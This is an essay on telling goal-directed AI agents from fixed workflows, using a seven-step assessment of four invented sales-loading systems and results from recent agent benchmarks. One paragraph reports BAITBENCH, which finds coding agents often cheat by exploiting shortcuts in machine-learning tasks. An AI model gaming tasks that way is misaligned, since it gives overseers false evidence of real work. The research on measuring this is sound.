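Suppose an engineer has to find out which of Systems P, L, C and M steer the sales into the database, and which only follow steps somebody arranged beforehand. All four produce the same results on an ordinary night, but she has a test copy of the whole set-up, so she can run each system as often as she likes and change one thing at a time.

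*Hierarchical Action Control* explains that psychologists who study animal learning call an action goal-directed only if it is sensitive both to changes in what it brings about and to changes in what that result is worth. This rule helps the assessor choose what to change in the sales job. She can change what the tools do and what the company wants. The rest of her assessment prepares for these changes or helps her interpret the results.

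### Seven steps

| Step | What stays the same | Result that favours agency | Who would reject the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the boundary and a candidate goal | Both, in all later steps | None yet | Barandiaran and colleagues, because an agent must draw its own boundary |
| 2. Compare the goal and a script as predictors | The system and its surroundings | The goal predicts better | Rajcic and Søgaard, because a good fit depends on the observer's choice of model |
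| 3. Change what the tools do | Instruction, model and scaffold | New calls that still get the sales loaded | Butlin, if the system learned by imitation |
| 4. Change the goal in one sentence | Tools, model and scaffold | Calls that serve the new goal | Barandiaran and Almendros, because a goal that others can replace isn't the system's own |
| 5. Block the usual route | The goal, and at least one other route | The system finds the other route | Perrier and Bennett, because adapting within one run doesn't show that an agent persists |
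| 6. Remove the written reasoning | Goal, tools and the blocked route | The system still finds the other route | People who think agents must act for reasons, because the text is the best sign of them |
| 7. Move the model to another scaffold | Model, tools and goal | The same goal still predicts the calls | People who count the scaffold as part of the agent, because this tests a different system |

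Someone who holds the engineering view would skip all seven steps and read the source code.

The engineer draws the boundary around each system's software, including its models, and leaves out the developers and the database. Her candidate goal is to have the correct sales in the database by 6 a.m. She defines this goal only by the state of the database, so it isn't tailored to the calls the systems make. She uses the same reference frame for all four systems because a different one might give a different verdict.

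### What normal runs leave open

The engineer then writes two predictors for each system. The goal predictor works out which tool would now do most to get the sales loaded. The script predictor follows a list of steps taken from the system's past runs and, where possible, its code. Before each call, both give a probability to each of the five tools. If a predictor gives probability $p$ to the tool that the system then calls, its score above chance is

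$$\log_2\frac{p}{0.2}\text{ bits}.$$

The figures here are invented. On normal runs of L, both predictors give each actual choice a probability of 0.8, so each scores $\log_2 4=2$ bits. On altered runs, the goal predictor still gives 0.8, but the script predictor gives only 0.1 and scores $\log_2 0.5=-1$ bit. For P, the two predictors' scores on altered runs are reversed, because P follows its steps even when another tool would serve the goal better.

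| Runs | Goal predictor | Script predictor | Goal predictor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, normal | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| L, altered | 2 bits | −1 bit | 3 bits per choice |
| P, normal | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| P, altered | −1 bit | 2 bits | −3 bits per choice |

A year of normal nights with six calls each would produce 2,190 choices and still leave the goal predictor's lead at zero. Three choices on altered runs of L would put it 9 bits ahead. If she began with even odds, the odds would then be 512 to 1 in its favor. MacDermott and colleagues also score a goal against chance, but they use natural logarithms. The comparison with a script follows Orseau and colleagues.

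Real scores on normal runs can be just as unhelpful for telling a pipeline from a loop. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a test of how well four language models followed a bank's conduct rules in five harnesses, including a fixed pipeline like P and a tool loop like L. Averaged over the models, each harness got between 87.3 and 92.1 per cent of cases right.

The comparison is fair only if the script predictor is as good as the engineer can make it. If she left out P's rule to send a message after a failed step, the script would predict P badly, and P would look less like a script than it is. She also has to choose altered runs that the system can finish with its own tools. Otherwise, waking the engineer on call may be the best way to get the sales loaded, and then both predictors would predict a message.

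### Changing the tools, the goal and the route

She changes what the tools do by swapping the loading tool's live and test modes, as in the earlier software update. L loads the file again in the other mode, but P's code checks only whether the load succeeded, so P leaves the sales in the test copy.

She should keep the form of the tool's replies the same. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) examines how the delivery of an error affects whether an agent retries, fixes the call or stops. If she changed the tool's effect and the form of its replies at the same time, she wouldn't know which change L had responded to.

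*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave 28 tools meaningless names, so an agent had to learn what each one did by trying it. It also moved some names from one tool to another between tasks. Fifteen models completed an average of 93 per cent of episodes with ordinary names, but only 3 per cent when meaningless names, moving names, random failures and time limits were combined.

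Most of that fall came from making the names meaningless, not from a failure to adapt when they moved. Meaningless names alone brought the average down to 32 per cent, and moving them reduced it to 23 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode in both conditions. Toh and colleagues add that agents tended to try one tool after another when they could have worked out where the names had gone. This is an inefficient way to adapt, but a system that finds the right tool by exhaustive search has still changed its behaviour in a way that serves its goal.

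The engineer changes the goal by replacing "sales" with "returned goods" in the instruction, which works for every system except P. Failing this step is only weak evidence against agency, because a bacterium can't be redirected with a sentence either. Passing it isn't conclusive. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes testing language-model agents by making an outcome worthless, but warns that behaviour in such simple tasks does little to narrow down the explanation. For example, L might load the right file only because training taught it to match a word in the prompt with a file name.

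A harder version changes the goal halfway through a run, when the record is already full of work towards the old one. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes web tasks in which a simulated user adds to a request, revises it or withdraws part of it. Withdrawals are a good test for L, because a system working from habit would probably do the withdrawn part anyway. In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and Expected (2025) found that GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 per cent of goal changes in conversations about airline bookings, against 48.6 per cent for a Gemini model, though both models are now old.

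A system may also have a mixture of two goals. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio and switched their goal between making profits and cutting emissions. Agents that had drifted from their intended goal usually stated a mixture of the two. The engineer should therefore score L's calls against the old goal, the new goal and a mixture, such as loading both files.

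She blocks the usual route by moving the files to another server and leaving a note in the old folder. There has to be another way to do the job, or she could learn nothing from a failure. *CostBench* (2025) includes tasks in which tools disappear or their costs change during a run, and it checks that the agent can still reach the goal after each kind of change.

She could also leave the usual route open and add a better one. A script can keep succeeding by the old route for years, so its ordinary results would never show that it had missed the better one. In *Δτ-Bench*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) changed a large collection of tools between runs, so that some tasks became longer and others shorter. They measured whether agents found both the shorter routes and replacements for broken ones. The best system completed only 42.3 per cent of tasks.

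### Removing the reasoning and changing the scaffold

The engineer removes L's written reasoning on a night when the files have moved, because L may get through a normal night by habit. If L still finds the new server, its model can do without the text. If it doesn't, the text was helping, as it was in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments with locked files. That text is part of L as built, so the failure doesn't change the verdict on L.

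Moving L's model to another scaffold can't change that verdict either, but it helps to show what the model contributes. Changing the scaffold can have a very large effect on success, as with ARC-AGI-3. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of a set of programming problems with one scaffold and 34 per cent with another.

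The size of the effect also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on another benchmark. The paper recommends testing a model in several scaffolds before crediting it with an advantage.

When a model is moved to a new scaffold, some of its tendencies may carry over more reliably than its success at tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) records how often coding agents cheat when a machine-learning task contains a shortcut. When the researchers moved two models from their own scaffolds to a shared one, GPT-5.4's rate went from 50.9 to 58.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 71.1 to 67.0 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only about 100 pairs of runs for each model, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.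 For L, the engineer should likewise check whether the same goal still predicts the model's calls, even if it completes fewer nights' work.

### The verdicts on P, L, C and M

The results below are invented, like the systems. They assume that the engineer has drawn each boundary around the software.

| Test | P | L | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictor on altered runs | Script | Goal | Goal | Goal |
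| Swapped loading modes | Leaves the sales in the test copy | Loads them again | Loads them again | Loads them again |
| New goal in one sentence | Needs new code | Loads the returned goods | Loads the returned goods | Loads the returned goods |
| Files on a new server | Messages the engineer and stops | Finds them | Finds them, using more model calls | Finds them |
| No written reasoning | Takes the same steps | Sometimes misses the new server | Sometimes gives a worker the wrong job | Has none to remove |
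| Another scaffold | The model still matches column names, but the steps stay in the old code | Same goal, fewer successes | Depends on which models move | Same goal, fewer successes |
| **Verdict** | Workflow, not an agent | Agent within one run | Agent as a group, within one run | Agent within one run |

L and M must get the same verdict because they have the same policy. C has more orchestration than P, since a controller coordinates its four models. But C's order of work changes with what has happened so far, in ways that get the sales loaded, whereas P's order stays the same until a programmer changes it. So orchestration is compatible with agency, which depends on whether the arrangement responds to its own effects.

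### How the assessment can go wrong

A system may fail an altered run simply because the run is too hard. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) wrote 830 questions that an agent could answer with either of two separate sequences of functions, drawn from a set of 4,450. When they disabled the function the agent tried first, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 71.4 to 41.1 per cent and GPT-4o's from 60.5 to 38.4 per cent.

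Much of these agents' failure was due to poor searching, which an observer might mistake for giving up on the goal. In 53 to 66 per cent of the failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers gave another model, Qwen 2.5, only the three functions relevant to each question, disabling one of them did little harm.

The engineer can check for this by giving L the new server's address. If L loads the file on six nights out of ten whether it is given the address or has to find the server, its difficulty isn't in finding another route. Everitt and colleagues correct for ability in a similar way, on a larger scale.

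They also warn of the opposite mistake. A language model can get stuck repeating the same output, which looks like persistence but may only be habit. If L calls the loading tool fifty times without changing anything, the engineer shouldn't count that as fifty attempts to reach the goal. Repeated calls can also do harm. If a load that seemed to fail had actually worked, the next one would store the sales twice.

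Memorised test cases can make a system look more adaptable than it is. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tested agents trained on records of successful runs. When the researchers changed the interface slightly, these agents often did much worse, while the performance of agents without this training hardly changed on average. The trained agents had partly learned the interface itself. A benchmark's own materials can also expose agents to content that overlaps with the test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) mentions a finding that an official scaffold for a customer-service benchmark gave agents worked examples that overlapped with the test questions.

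Error handling can look like evidence of a goal when it covers exactly the changes that the engineer tries, as P's would if its developer added the branch for a note in the old folder. If the engineer adds the same branch to her script predictor, the script will keep its 2 bits and P's success won't count as evidence of a goal. She has to add the branch before the altered runs, because she could make a script fit any result by extending it after every surprise.

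L might have learned an equivalent branch in training, and she can't tell from its weights whether it did. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes how to train models on runs that contain unexpected tool results followed by a correct recovery. Such training may well produce better agents, but testing them on the same kinds of disturbance would mostly show that the training had worked.

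In C, the engineer could mistakenly credit the workers with the controller's adaptation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a system called Puppeteer, in which training changes only the controller. Any improvement from that training comes from better choices about which worker goes next.

She can test C by replacing its controller with a fixed order of work, replacing its workers with plain tools, or doing both. The results might be as follows, using invented success rates on altered runs.

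| | C's own workers | Plain tools |
|---|---|---|
| C's own controller | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fixed order of work | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The controller adds 0.6 with either set of workers, while the workers add only 0.1 with either controller. So nearly all of the adaptation depends on the controller, and a worker tested alone might not qualify as an agent. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a member's contribution depends on where its output goes and how the others use it, so these figures apply only to C's present arrangement.

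Controllers could still improve a lot. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine main agents that had to keep working while results from other agents came in. They did worst when they received duplicate reports or when agents they had started failed. Telling three of the main agents to rebuild their plan after every result helped only slightly.

### A benchmark that breaks tools in mid-task

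Several recent benchmarks change an agent's surroundings while it works. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), events happen regardless of what the agent does. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a change can depend on the time or the agent's location. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) includes decisions whose hidden rules change without warning. *DynaWeave* (2026) is closest to the engineer's method because it pairs each altered task with an unaltered version that has the same tools and rules.

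ToolMaze, from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), is the most informative test of what an agent does when its usual route is blocked. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks at four levels of complexity. A task might require the agent to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. Tasks at the lowest level have only one route, while those at higher levels have equivalent tools or whole alternative sequences. The researchers mapped each task before writing it in ordinary language, so they know the valid routes and can count unnecessary calls.

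Every task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults. A fault either produces an error message or silently returns a false result, such as a negative number of items in stock, and it either disappears when the agent tries again or lasts for the rest of the run. When several tools could do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so no agent can avoid it by luck.

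Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, with and without a warning in the prompt that tools might fail. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models each completed.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | – | 71.3 | – |
| Error message, goes away | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Error message, lasts | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
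| False result, goes away | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| False result, lasts | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

Recovering from an error that goes away is weak evidence of agency, since a programmer could make P retry with one line of code. Responses to lasting errors are better evidence, because the agent usually has to find another route. But a quarter of the tasks have no other route, so the right response is to stop, which P does after any failed step. The averages for lasting errors therefore combine cases that could reveal agency with cases that a simple workflow could handle.

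False results are harder to interpret, because an agent that believes a wrong number may still be pursuing its goal. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) also found that silent failures caused especially large drops in performance. In ToolMaze, the warning raised Gemini's success from 6.8 to 43.3 per cent when the false result was temporary. Gemini had no new tools, so it could apparently detect many of these faults but didn't look for them without the warning. But the warning also outlined ways to recover, and that advice may explain some of the gain.

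Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success when there were no faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery when there were. This fits the view that the ability to adapt is partly separate from ordinary capability, though six models from several developers are too few to be sure.

ToolMaze never changes the agent's goal, so it can't show whether an agent responds to what a result is worth. All nine systems it tested were language models choosing their own calls, so it has no fixed program to compare them with. Zhu and colleagues could add one that retries once and then works through a list of equivalent tools. If the models beat that program on tasks where an error is lasting but another route exists, their lead would be much better evidence of agency than their success rates alone.
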